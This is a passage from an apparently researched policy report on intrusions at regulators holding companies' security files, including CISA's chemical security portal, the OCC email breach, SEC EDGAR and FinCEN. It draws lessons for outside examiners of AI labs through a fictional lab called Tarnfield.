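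If EMA had deposited such a list of hashes, the outside body could have checked the leaked files against it and announced how many matched without publishing their contents. That would have partly answered the complaint that EMA offered no proof. This check would not have worked on screenshots, because a picture of an email is a different file from the email and has a different hash. Someone would have had to find the original email, use its hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since the deposit, and compare it with the screenshot by eye.

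A failed hash match doesn't prove forgery either. The leaked file might be an unregistered early draft, or a genuine document that the thief saved in another format. A successful match proves only that the text is genuine. It can't show what the thief left out, or whether the fault described in the email still existed a month later. The techniques EMA described were selecting, combining and retitling. Hashes would have exposed the added titles but not the selection.

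Signatures can also help the thief, because any journalist can use the examiner's signature to confirm that a stolen file is authentic. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages automatically, so a thief who copies raw emails may already have that proof. An examiner that wants to choose when to confirm a document's authenticity can hash its records and leave them unsigned. Neither method helps if the intruder altered a record before the examiner registered it, or stole the signing key.

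The examiner can address part of the confidentiality problem by hashing each paragraph of a report separately. It attaches a fresh random string *r* to each paragraph *p*, computes the hash *H*(*r*, *p*), then hashes the whole list of results and publishes that one final hash. If a doctored version of paragraph 4 appears later, the examiner releases the true paragraph 4, its random string and the list of paragraph hashes. Anyone can then recompute the hash of paragraph 4, find it on the list, and check that the list produces the published value, while the other paragraphs remain secret.

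The random strings are necessary because security findings are often easy to guess. The file on the fictional lab Tarnfield said that 40 gigabytes of daily traffic would trigger an alert. Without a random string, a spy who knew the wording of that sentence could hash it with every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which hash matched.

### A doctored report on an AI lab

Suppose that intruders steal the assessor's file on Tarnfield, wait until April, the week before the lab releases a new model, and post a dozen screenshots. Nearly all the text is genuine, including the line about a second copy of the weights on the research cluster. But they have cropped out the note that Tarnfield would move the copy in March, which it did, and added the heading "Unsecured weights: do not tell the regulator."

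Tarnfield can't call the leak a fake, because any employee could discredit the lab by confirming one line to a reporter. If it disputes only the heading, it seems to confirm the "force submit" option and the names of the four engineers who can use it. If it explains that the copy has moved, the next intruder will know not to search the research cluster. EMA could at least point the public to its published assessment reports, but the facts that would reassure the public about an AI lab are often facts that spies want.

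Tarnfield would also have a motive to claim forgery even if every page were real. The public can't tell whether the report was doctored or the lab was careless, and the assessor isn't an ideal judge either, because the lab pays it. A separate body with access to the originals could compare them in confidence and publish a short verdict on which pages are genuine, what the thieves added, and whether the examiner still stands by its conclusions. There is a rough precedent in the medicines case, where Pfizer and EMA both pointed out that an official laboratory in a member state tests every batch of vaccine independently, so the public had a reassurance that did not depend on EMA's word.

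Before any leak, assessors can publish a brief conclusion when they finish a review, giving the number of serious weaknesses they found and how many the lab has since fixed. Readers can then check a doctored excerpt against it. The summary would reveal little that is secret, provided it doesn't say where the unfixed weaknesses are. It would also help to explain publicly that a working file consists mostly of problems, because finding problems is the assessor's job, and that almost any page from the middle of a review will look alarming.

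The first statement after a leak should claim only what the examiner has checked. On 12 January EMA could truthfully have said that some of the files were genuine, that it was comparing them with the originals, and that officials had dealt with the concerns in them before approving the vaccine. It would not have had to narrow that statement later. For Tarnfield, the private response is just as urgent. A doctored page may describe an invented weakness and send the security team to the wrong building, so the assessor has to give the lab the true file at once, over a channel the intruders haven't reached. Companies that see an examiner handle a leak badly will tell it less in future.

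## The intrusion into the US chemical security portal, 2024

In January 2024 someone broke into a device attached to the online portal where American chemical plants had filed descriptions of their own defenses. The plants filed them under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a program run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Outside AI, this is the closest precedent for a break-in at a regulator that holds many companies' defense plans, whereas the files that drug companies sent to EMA described their products.

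### What the plants filed

CFATS was meant to keep terrorists from turning industrial chemicals into weapons. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, any site with more than a set quantity of one of over 300 listed chemicals had to report it, including universities, hospitals and paint makers as well as chemical manufacturers. Sites reported through an online survey called the Top-Screen, which CISA used to decide which sites were high-risk. By the end there were about 3,200 high-risk sites, and each had to file a vulnerability assessment and a site security plan.

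CISA (2024) described these files in a letter to the sites. The Top-Screen covered the site's layout, its chemicals and how it stored them. The vulnerability assessment named critical assets and potential weaknesses, such as missing training. The security plan listed the measures a site had and those it intended to add, down to the type of fence, lock and alarm. An attacker would learn much the same from the file on the fictional lab Tarnfield.

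CISA needed most of this, since it had to approve each plan and then send inspectors to check it. By its own figures, more than a third of inspections turned up security gaps. (The figures come from a page urging Congress to revive the program.)

The portal also held the names of people who wanted access to restricted areas, which CISA checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, said the checks had identified "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties over the years, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. The portal had by then accumulated records on 506,191 people. Finding even one terrorist might justify the checks, but CISA had much less reason to keep the names of people whose checks found nothing and who had left the job.

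### The program ends and the files stay

Congress had authorized CFATS only until 27 July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Senator Rand Paul argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies. From 28 July CISA could no longer demand filings, inspect sites or enforce their security plans. Companies could not log in to the portal either, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program EXPIRES* (SAFTENG, a trade site).

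CISA kept the files that the sites had submitted. Its public notice *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) describes the agency as continuing to "possess and safeguard" them. When the intrusion occurred, almost six months after the program lapsed, the portal still held filings going back to June 2007.

### 23 to 26 January 2024

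The intruder came in through Connect Secure, a remote-access appliance from the software company Ivanti. Staff outside the office log in to it to use internal systems, so it must be reachable from the internet and trusted by those systems. Ivanti had disclosed two zero-days in the appliance earlier in January, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. One let an attacker skip the login, and the other let an attacker run commands. On 19 January CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against the flaws. According to CISA, the intrusion into its portal began four days later.

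The intruder installed a web shell on the appliance, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. A web shell is a small program that an attacker leaves on a server and operates remotely through web requests. This one could run commands and write files on the device, and the intruder used it several times over two days. CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the appliance or copied any data.

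CISA learned of the intrusion from outsiders, according to two documents that Senator Charles Grassley (2025), an Iowa Republican who investigated the breach, attached to a letter. One is a DHS notice to Congress. The other is a reply from Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, who wrote that a security researcher and one of CISA's vendors had alerted the agency on 25 and 26 January. CISA's letter to the sites said that it had "identified potentially malicious activity" on 26 January, which makes it sound as if CISA had caught the intruder itself. Unlike CISA, FireEye and EMA noticed odd logins on their own networks.

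Easterly also wrote that CISA had "rapidly complied" with its own order of 19 January, including on the systems the intruder reached. If so, the protective steps either came too late or did not work, but she did not say which in her reply.

The intruder also compromised a second system, the CISA Gateway, which gives officials at various levels of government access to security assessment tools, according to IT Brew's *CISA, nation’s top cybersecurity agency, was hacked* (2024). CISA has published much less about this system. The lack of detail matters because, if the Gateway stored completed assessments of other infrastructure, a spy would value them at least as much as the chemical plants' files.

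Nobody has officially named the intruder. DHS told Congress in April that the tactics were consistent with what CISA had published about state-sponsored hackers and Ivanti devices. The Washington Times (2024) noted that Mandiant had linked attacks on Ivanti's Connect Secure that January to Chinese espionage. This is thin evidence about one intrusion, because the flaws were public by 23 January and other hackers could have been using them too.

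### What "no evidence of exfiltration" is worth

In April, DHS told Congress that the portal was "antiquated" and gave investigators limited visibility, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence." CISA's June letter to the plants left that out and said its investigation had found no evidence of exfiltration. CISA may have learned more in between, since the analysis was unfinished in April and the June letter called the investigation concluded. But further analysis can't recover records that an old system never made. In a July webinar, Murray still said, "We hope that our security measures worked," and added that CISA had no evidence that they hadn't.

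How much this should reassure a plant depends on how likely investigators were to find traces of a theft if one occurred. Suppose theft and no theft were equally likely before the investigation, and investigators would find traces of a real theft with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the probability that a theft occurred is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). For a well-monitored system where *d* is 95 percent, that is about 5 percent. Where *d* is 20 percent, it is 44 percent, only slightly below the initial 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a report of no evidence of theft can mean very different things from two different victims.

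Logs are the main thing that raises *d*. A record of network traffic shows how much data left the system, when, and to what address. A record of file access shows which account opened which plan, and it matters more to an examiner because a security plan is small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. An access log that covers all four days and shows no one opening a plan would be real evidence that none was taken through the portal's own pages. It still wouldn't show whether someone had bypassed those pages and copied the database directly. Detecting that requires a log of the machine itself.

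The logs also have to be somewhere the intruder can't edit them. Someone who can run commands on an appliance may be able to alter its logs, so a clean log stored there is weak evidence that no one broke in. Ivanti supplied a tool for checking whether a device had been compromised, but TechTarget reported that CISA tested it in a lab and concluded that it was not sufficient. Logs that the device immediately sends to another computer are much stronger evidence.

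CISA's other reassurance was that it had encrypted the portal's data with AES-256, a strong standard method that protects the data if someone copies the disk. But a portal has to decrypt a file to show it to a legitimate user, so encryption does less against an intruder who can pose as one. DHS also told Congress that CISA had found copies of the encryption keys stored inside the portal's environment, though CISA reported that the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder. The plants heard only that the keys were hidden. That may well be true, but it assumes that the intruder never got beyond the appliance, and limited visibility made that hard to confirm.

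In CISA's favor, the intruder had only two days, compared with a couple of months for FireEye's intruders. Murray said the only evidence was that someone had placed the web shell and "pinged" it to check that it answered. Someone planting web shells on every vulnerable appliance may never have found out what was behind this one. It seems most likely that the intruder took nothing, but operators of plants that store toxic gas would want stronger assurance.

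### 146 days to warn the plants

The public first learned of the intrusion from The Record's article *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise*, published before officials had confirmed the systems' names.

| Date in 2024 | Days since detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 0 | CISA takes the portal offline |
| 8 March | 42 | The Record reports the intrusion |
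| 25 March | 59 | DHS decides that it was a "major incident" |
| 29 March | 63 | DHS notifies Congress |
| 21 April | 86 | DHS sends Congress a fuller account |
| 20 June | 146 | CISA writes to the plants |

Once DHS decides that an incident is major, it has seven days to tell Congress and, under a departmental directive, 72 hours to convene a breach response team. DHS took 59 days to decide that this incident was major, and it met both deadlines by counting from that decision on 25 March.

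Personal data seems to have triggered this process. DHS's notice to Congress mentions the vulnerability assessments and security plans only in passing, adding that much of this information may be publicly available. Most of the rest concerns the 506,191 people. Every record had a full name and date of birth, fewer than half gave citizenship, and under 1 percent contained anything like a passport number. DHS judged the risk to these people moderate. The records would be of fairly little use to an identity thief but might be more useful to a spy or terrorist, because each person listed had sought access to a restricted part of a dangerous site.

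CISA could not write directly to the half a million people it needed to warn because it had no authority to collect their addresses. It asked the plants to pass on the warning, voluntarily and without payment, but some of its emails to the companies bounced because the contacts had moved on. Collecting less data is usually good practice for an examiner, and here it meant that a thief could not have stolen anyone's home address. But CISA then had to rely on employers from years before to reach these people, who had until 2 February 2025 to sign up for free identity protection.

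CISA gave the plants little they could act on. It encouraged them to maintain their security measures and change any passwords they had reused. It could not tell a plant which of the plant's files the intruder had opened, information the plant would need to make the right changes. Since the lapse, CISA had also had no power to make plants revise their plans. Murray told the companies to judge the risk for themselves.

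Grassley (2024) sent CISA nine questions in July 2024. By his count, Easterly's reply left four unanswered: which systems the intruder had breached, which organizations and people were affected, what CISA would do to prevent a repeat, and who was responsible. In March 2025 he asked again, and added questions about whether the forensic analysis was finished and whether anyone had taken the vetting data. CISA declined to comment to The Washington Times (2025) and does not appear to have published an answer.

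Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again in June 2026, after press reports that a contractor's employee had left CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public folder on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders had again raised the alarm, and some of the keys reportedly still worked 48 hours after the folder came down. A spokesperson said there was "no indication" that any sensitive data had been compromised. In the same letter, Grassley wrote that the 2024 attack had "released" critical information about US infrastructure. In 2024 he had written "potentially exposing," and no public evidence had appeared since then to justify the stronger word.

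### The rules for chemical vulnerability information

The government had long considered these files dangerous in the wrong hands. It protected them as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), a category that covered vulnerability assessments, security plans, inspection records and the government's letters about them. *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the handling rules. Anyone who had such a document had to lock it in a safe or similar container when not holding it, mark every page, and show it only to people who needed it for their work. The rules also covered conversations, and anyone who heard protected information was supposed to make reasonable efforts to write it down and mark the note.

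Readers also had to take training and become authorized users, according to CISA's *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*. In 2022 alone, 14,252 people applied. The public could not obtain the files through freedom of information requests, and in legal proceedings the government could ask a judge to let it provide a summary instead.

These measures guard against careless employees, curious outsiders and opposing lawyers, but do much less against hackers. The rules require only "reasonable steps" to protect electronic data and don't mention encryption, logs or internet connections. A paper copy of one plant's plan therefore had to be kept in a safe, while a database of every plant's plans needed no particular protection. General federal security standards did apply to the portal, but CISA carried out the assessment that cleared its own systems to operate.

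The rules also do not require anyone to tell a plant that its protected information has leaked. Someone who learns that such information has reached the wrong person must promptly tell the Executive Assistant Director, a CISA official. When CISA itself loses the information, the required notice goes only to CISA.

### Keeping files after their purpose has gone

The rules also required private holders to destroy protected material completely once they no longer needed it for security work. DHS had to do the same when it no longer needed the material, subject to the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions and essential transactions.

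These rules lapsed with the program's authority. CISA describes the text as "inactive" and relies instead on a more general law, which requires it to protect the material from unauthorized disclosure and use it only for official duties. The passage it cites does not mention destroying the material. The end of the program therefore suspended the rule on whether the files were still necessary, at the point when that question should have been asked.

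CISA had defensible reasons for keeping the files. The administration wanted the program back, and after the House voted 409 to 1 in favor, a revival within months must have looked likely. Deleting the files would have forced thousands of sites to start again and might have broken federal records law. Officials were also still asking to see them.

In an earlier version of its notice, CISA estimated that 150 people a year would apply for access to protected files if Congress didn't revive the program, compared with 20,000 if it did. CISA didn't need a live portal to serve 150 applicants a year. It could have moved the files to offline storage and had staff retrieve them on request, which would have kept every record and left nothing worth stealing behind the remote-access appliance. It took the portal offline only after the intrusion.

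Waiting for Congress could also go on indefinitely. By late 2024 Coyle was arguing in *CFATS is dead* that CISA and Congress had kept the program "on life support" and that it would never return, because Rand Paul was about to chair the Senate committee responsible for it. The regulations were still in the federal code in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*. A regulator of AI labs could face the same situation if its law expired, or if a lab closed or fell outside the law's scope. The law that lets it collect security plans could set one date for taking them offline and a later date for destroying them, so that nobody has to make those decisions while hoping for a renewal.

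Such files can still be harmful when they are old. Since July 2023 the plants have been free to abandon the measures in their plans, so some of the details must now be wrong. But companies seldom move their storage tanks, and an old vulnerability assessment may describe a weakness that nobody has since been required to fix. Under the handling rules, a plant had no right to ask for its files back or to find out whether DHS had destroyed them.

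## Intrusions at US financial regulators, 2016 to 2026

The intruder at CISA broke into a device attached to the system that stored the agency's files. An intruder at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, read staff email for well over a year and apparently never needed access to its filing system.

The OCC oversees more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to Sagalow (2025) of S&P Global. Its examiners collect supervisory information, the confidential material a regulator gathers or writes while examining a company. Much of it is financial, but banks also regularly send the OCC reports on their cybersecurity protections and vulnerability assessments, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Banks also pass on the contents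 of National Security Letters, secret government demands for records that can identify the targets of espionage and terrorism investigations. A foreign intelligence service could use such a letter to learn which of its agents the US was watching.

### An account that belonged to a program

The OCC keeps its staff's email in Microsoft's cloud. A service account there, a type of account that programs use for routine jobs, had administrative privileges, so whoever controlled it could open other users' mailboxes without their passwords. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter on 14 April 2025 that an unauthorized user had used the account to read emails and attachments.

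Service accounts are hard to protect. A login system can ask an employee for a code from their phone, but a program has no phone, so many service accounts rely on a stored password or key. Defenders also have fewer clues that a service account has been compromised. Odd logins on employees' accounts exposed the intruders at FireEye and EMA, but a program has no working hours, so defenders have to look at what the account opens and where it connects from. Microsoft's investigators noticed that the account was interacting with mailboxes in unusual ways and that its logins came from a location linked to a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its users are.

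The OCC has not explained publicly how the intruder took over the account. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings" that had led to the breach, according to the OCC's (2025) news release of 8 April. His wording suggests that someone inside had reported a relevant weakness and nobody had acted on it, although "any" leaves room for doubt. About a decade earlier, Treasury's inspector general had published an audit titled *OCC’s Network and Systems Security Controls Were Deficient*, but an audit that old is weak evidence about one cloud account.

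In a July 2024 report, the OCC said it had a "comprehensive" security program that protected sensitive supervisory information, among other things, according to The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach*. Based on dates reported in the press, the intruder had been reading the agency's email for about a year by then.

### Two months from warning to Congress

Microsoft warned the OCC on 11 February 2025. The next day the OCC confirmed that the activity was unauthorized, disabled the account and reported the incident to CISA. It hired Mandiant (formerly FireEye), and later CrowdStrike, to investigate. Both firms reported no sign that the intruder had moved elsewhere in the OCC's systems.

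The OCC issued a brief public notice on 26 February. It had checked its email logs back to 2022 and found a "limited number" of affected accounts, according to TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach*. The OCC said there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On 7 April it classified the breach as a "major incident," and it told Congress the next day.

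The OCC's public statements refer only to "a number of" accounts, and the more specific numbers come from the press. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, reported that the breach affected about 103 regulators and roughly 150,000 emails, citing unnamed sources and a draft letter to Congress. They wrote that the access began in May 2023, while Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives June 2023 and "more than 150,000" emails. On either date, the intruder had access for about 20 months. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the mailboxes belonged to senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, among others.

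In the draft letter, the OCC called the breach "major" because it was likely to harm public confidence. The law also allows an agency to cite harm to national security or the economy, as Banking Dive explains. The OCC may have found no such harm, but the letter of 14 April suggests that it was still looking, since the agency and a contractor were still reading the stolen messages.

CISA could not tell whether its intruder had copied anything because its old portal kept poor records. The OCC, however, said by mid-April that it knew which mailboxes its intruder had opened and on what dates, as well as which messages and attachments. It still didn't know what most of them contained. Reading 150,000 emails at one minute each would take 2,500 hours, not counting attachments. The OCC used data scientists, and specialists from several branches of bank supervision were brought together to judge their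 findings. A regulator that labels its messages by company, even roughly, could produce a first list of victims much sooner.

Some banks learned how serious the breach was only when Bloomberg reported it in April, according to Robertson and colleagues. Hood wrote to the banks' chief executives 61 days after the OCC had confirmed the intrusion. Under a rule that the OCC issued jointly with two other regulators, a bank must report a serious computer incident to its regulator within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The rule requires only a first notice, not an account of the damage, but the OCC could have sent the banks a similar notice in February, telling them that some of their correspondence with the agency might be affected.

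### Who was reading

No government body appears to have named the intruder. Two months earlier, Treasury had disclosed another intrusion by Chinese state-backed hackers, but Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear whether the two were related. Both affected the same department, but that is weak evidence that the same attacker was responsible.

Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told CyberScoop that regulators' email could amount to "a blueprint of sector-level risk in the U.S.," which a state could use to destabilize markets or choose banks to attack. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a 'major' cybersecurity incident* also allows for a financial motive. Someone who knew before the market did that a regulator doubted a bank's finances could bet against the bank's shares. The length of the intrusion fits espionage better than crime, because criminals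 usually want to be paid sooner, but an inside trader would also benefit from waiting.

The OCC was checking whether any of the stolen material had appeared on the dark web, where criminals sell stolen data, but it had no answer in April, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. If the search found nothing, that would mostly be evidence against ordinary criminals, since an intelligence service has no reason to sell the data.

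### Why findings end up in email

Banks could already send sensitive files to the OCC through official channels, either a portal called BankNet or a service called Large File Transfer. The most sensitive material still ended up in email, and this would probably happen at most examining agencies, largely for reasons other than carelessness.

A file leaves the portal when someone downloads it to work on it. An examiner who wants a second opinion emails the file or the paragraph that worries her, and each reply includes the earlier messages. Her manager asks for a summary and forwards it to his own manager with summaries from other teams. A senior official's mailbox may therefore contain less detail about any one bank but the worst news about dozens of them. Emails also contain information that never reaches the official file, such as a suspicion that a bank's answer was evasive.

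Suppose the fictional lab Tarnfield had filed a 90-page description of its defenses through a regulator's well-guarded portal. The examiner reads it and emails a colleague its most damaging detail: "They only get an alert at 40 gigabytes a day. Doesn't that seem high?" Software that scans outgoing mail for sensitive documents would probably let the message through, because it has no attachment or confidentiality marking.

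Lisa Sotto, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow that she would have hoped the OCC knew to move some information to a more secure archive. She also thought it "extremely difficult" to make sure all of it is moved when people communicate so much by email. Deleting old messages limits what a thief can copy in a single break-in, but it would have done much less here, because an intruder who stays for 20 months can read each message as it arrives.

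After the news, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, confirmed that it mainly corresponded with banks through a secure email portal, a practice that began during the pandemic. Such a portal can protect a bank's message on its way to the examiner, but the examiner can still discuss the message with colleagues in ordinary email.

### The banks cut back

Bloomberg reported in mid-April 2025 that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically. According to Banking Dive, The Wall Street Journal reported the same of Bank of America. But The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* says Bank of America rerouted its data through channels it considered more secure. Nobody established what Wells Fargo or Goldman Sachs did. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the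 banks declined to comment or did not reply.

Citigroup kept sharing information with the OCC. Bloomberg pointed out that Citi was under tighter oversight than its peers because of an OCC consent order, a formal agreement to fix problems the regulator has found. Banking Dive's source said that Citi had no need to change because it did not send such material by email. Both explanations may be true. The first would mean that the OCC's access depended partly on how much each bank feared the agency, and the second that Citi had already taken the precaution the other banks were now hurrying to adopt.

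Sagalow described the pause as still in place on 1 May 2025, so it lasted at least two weeks. The banks don't seem to have announced when it ended.

The OCC made several promises to win back the banks. It said it would invite every institution to a call by 10 April and notify each one whose data the intruder had accessed, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). In his letter, Hood also promised regular meetings, as well as reviews of BankNet and Large File Transfer by both Mandiant and CrowdStrike, and said the banks would receive the results. He said the OCC would hire outside lawyers to evaluate its security policies, and that it had reset every credential in its Microsoft system and tightened oversight of the contractor that ran the email.

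The most useful promise was to tell all the banks which email domains appeared in the stolen messages. A bank that found its domain on the list could search its sent mail for everything it had written to OCC staff during the intrusion, without waiting for the OCC to finish reading them. The bank would then know what the intruder might have seen and could start changing it. The search would miss messages OCC staff had sent one another about the bank, which would contain their judgments. An examiner of AI labs could make the same promise within days of a breach.

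### What a supervisor loses

The banks still allowed examinations, and the OCC said its on-site examiners could see what they needed. Cutting the electronic link mainly limits the rest of the agency. An examiner at a bank can read a vulnerability assessment there but can't easily send it to a specialist in Washington or compare it with those of other banks. Advisers suggested paper and flash drives to Sagalow as alternatives.

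David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, sympathized with the banks' security concerns but called the pause "historic" and said it signaled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC." Goss thought the banks' position was reasonable, since they owe confidentiality to other parties under laws and contracts. Goss seems more accurate about the banks' motives, because the reports describe a change in how they delivered information and no refusal to provide it. Weber has a point about the OCC's authority. The law lets the OCC demand a bank's records, yet for at least two weeks some of the largest banks decided how the regulator would receive them, and the OCC responded with reassurances.

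The OCC could cope with the pause in file sharing because it has examiners on site and legal powers. Many evaluators of AI labs have neither. If a lab stopped sending files to an outside evaluator that worked remotely and by agreement, the evaluator would have nothing to review. The pause's effect on the OCC's oversight is unknown because nobody has published a list of the problems the agency missed in the spring of 2025.

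When a bank pauses sharing, the regulator at least knows that something is missing, but it may not notice if the bank instead makes its next vulnerability assessment vaguer.

Marc Bleicher of the security firm Surefire Cyber told Bloomberg that the stolen material could also help someone carry out follow-on attacks on banks or extort them. That risk was greatest for the banks whose assessments were the most detailed and candid.

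### A flaw in the official portal

In late February 2026, a year after the first public notice, the OCC found a vulnerability in BankNet and related systems, including Large File Transfer. It fixed the flaw on 26 February and suspended access to the systems, according to Independent Banker's *OCC reports BankNet vulnerability* (2026). The agency said it had not identified any unauthorized access to confidential bank information. It later restored the portal and promised enhanced monitoring.

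These were the systems that Hood had asked Mandiant and CrowdStrike to review. Either the reviews missed the flaw or it appeared later. A portal is better than email only while it stays secure, and it concentrates records that email scatters across many places. The OCC listed nine affected systems, including Money Laundering Risk and Case Analysis Management Program, so one flaw affected several kinds of record. But the OCC could take those systems offline, inspect them and restore them, which would be much harder with the whole agency's email.

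The OCC also reorganized to give information technology and security more weight. The National CIO Review's *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security* warns that such reorganizations "only go so far" if habits stay the same. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, told a House hearing in December 2026 that the agency had hired a new security chief and a technology chief from the banking industry and was turning a "critical eye" on its public-facing portals.

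### The SEC's filing system, 2016

People had already profited quickly from files held by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Public companies send their financial reports to the SEC's EDGAR system, which publishes most of them soon afterward. A company can first submit a test filing to check that the system accepts the format. Some companies used their real, unannounced earnings in these tests, so EDGAR's test filings contained information that could move share prices.

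Hackers exploited a software flaw at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2016. The SEC noticed and patched the flaw that year, but said it learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information the hackers took. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, disclosed the intrusion to the public the following month.

In January 2019 the SEC sued Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian hacker, six traders in California, Ukraine and Russia, and two companies. It alleged that they had traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey separately indicted Ieremenko and another Ukrainian, Artem Radchenko. In one trade, according to prosecutors, the hackers took a company's test filing six minutes after the company uploaded it, and an accomplice bought about $2.4 million of its shares before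 the announcement that afternoon. These are allegations. The State Department was still offering rewards for information about the two men in 2020.

The SEC had already charged Ieremenko and others in 2015 over break-ins at newswires, which receive companies' press releases before publication. In both schemes, the thieves targeted an intermediary that briefly held many companies' news, rather than the companies themselves. The stolen information was valuable for only a few hours, but stealing it was enough to support a business.

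The trading also gave investigators evidence that espionage seldom leaves. Brokerage records show who bought which shares and when, so the SEC could match suspicious trades with stolen filings. A government that copies an AI lab's security assessment doesn't have to trade on it, so the theft may never show up in anyone's records.

The SEC didn't need real figures in the test filings, since made-up numbers would have tested the format just as well. It later stopped collecting Social Security numbers and birth dates on several EDGAR forms after concluding that it didn't need them. An examiner can do a lot to limit this kind of loss because it controls the forms.

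### Treasury and its support supplier, 2024

In December 2024, Treasury told Congress that Chinese state-backed hackers had accessed some of its workstations and unclassified documents. The hackers had stolen a key to the cloud version of software from the company BeyondTrust, which lets support staff control users' computers remotely, and used it to get past the service's security. Treasury learned of the theft from BeyondTrust on 8 December. The computers the hackers accessed included that of the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen. China denied responsibility.

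CNN reported in January 2025, citing US officials, that the hackers had also breached the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Treasury chairs the committee, which decides whether a foreign purchase of an American company threatens national security. Other news outlets reported that the hackers had reached the office that administers sanctions. The reports do not establish that anyone took a company's CFIUS filing.

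CFIUS is a particularly good target for a government whose companies are trying to buy American ones. The parties to a deal tell the committee about their ownership, technology and important customers, and its staff record their concerns. If the buyer's government read those notes, it could advise the buyer on how to structure the next offer and learn which obscure suppliers the United States considers too important to sell.

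Treasury said the documents were unclassified, but that should give the companies concerned little reassurance. Governments classify their own secrets, so a company's trade secrets or network plans are normally unclassified, however valuable they are. A private assessor's report on an AI lab would normally be unclassified too.

The US government identified people in the Treasury case, unlike in the OCC case. In January 2025, Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to the intrusion. In March, the Justice Department indicted 12 Chinese nationals with ties to China's Ministry of State Security or to i-Soon, a hacking contractor. CyberScoop connects those indictments with the Treasury intrusion.

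### FinCEN, November 2026

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports. Banks, casinos and other firms must file one when a customer's transactions look like money laundering or another crime, and they must not tell the customer about it. Investigators use the reports in criminal, tax and national security cases.

On 24 November 2026, FinCEN posted an alert on its filing website saying it was investigating an incident that had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems." It said it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. ABC News quoted the alert in *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems* (2026), and Trapnell (2026) reported it for Newsweek in *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*. FinCEN did not say which systems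 the intruder had reached, how, for how long, or whether any data had been taken.

Automated batches from companies that file for banks had been failing since 18 November, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*. The batches travel through a channel called Secure Data Transfer Mode. *FinCEN’s Holiday Hack*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that wants less financial surveillance, concludes that this channel was the main target. FinCEN has not confirmed that, and the batches could also have failed because defenders switched the channel off.

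CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* cites a source who said there was no evidence of a breach of the databases that record who owns companies. Reuters reported the same about those databases and the one that holds the banks' reports, according to Eurasia Review's *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning*. Both claims come from unnamed people in the first days of an investigation. At the same stage of its own breach, the OCC also described a limited incident, which it later called major. The New York Times also reported that day that someone had breached an unclassified intelligence analysis system used by the CIA, but nobody has publicly linked the two intrusions.

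If someone did read the reports, the most valuable thing for a spy or money launderer to learn may be that a report exists. He would then know that a bank had noticed an account, and he could move the money before an investigator arrived. Brad Smith of Microsoft suggested much the same counterintelligence motive for the FireEye theft.

The incident weakened oversight even without a confirmed theft. FinCEN gave firms that used the automated channel until 30 December to file anything due between 18 November and 29 December, according to Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026). A day later, the OCC and three other regulators announced that they would not punish banks for reports they missed because of the disruption, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026). Banks still had to watch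 for suspicious transactions, and they could telephone FinCEN's hotline in urgent cases. Some banks had already chosen to send their regulator less information in 2025.

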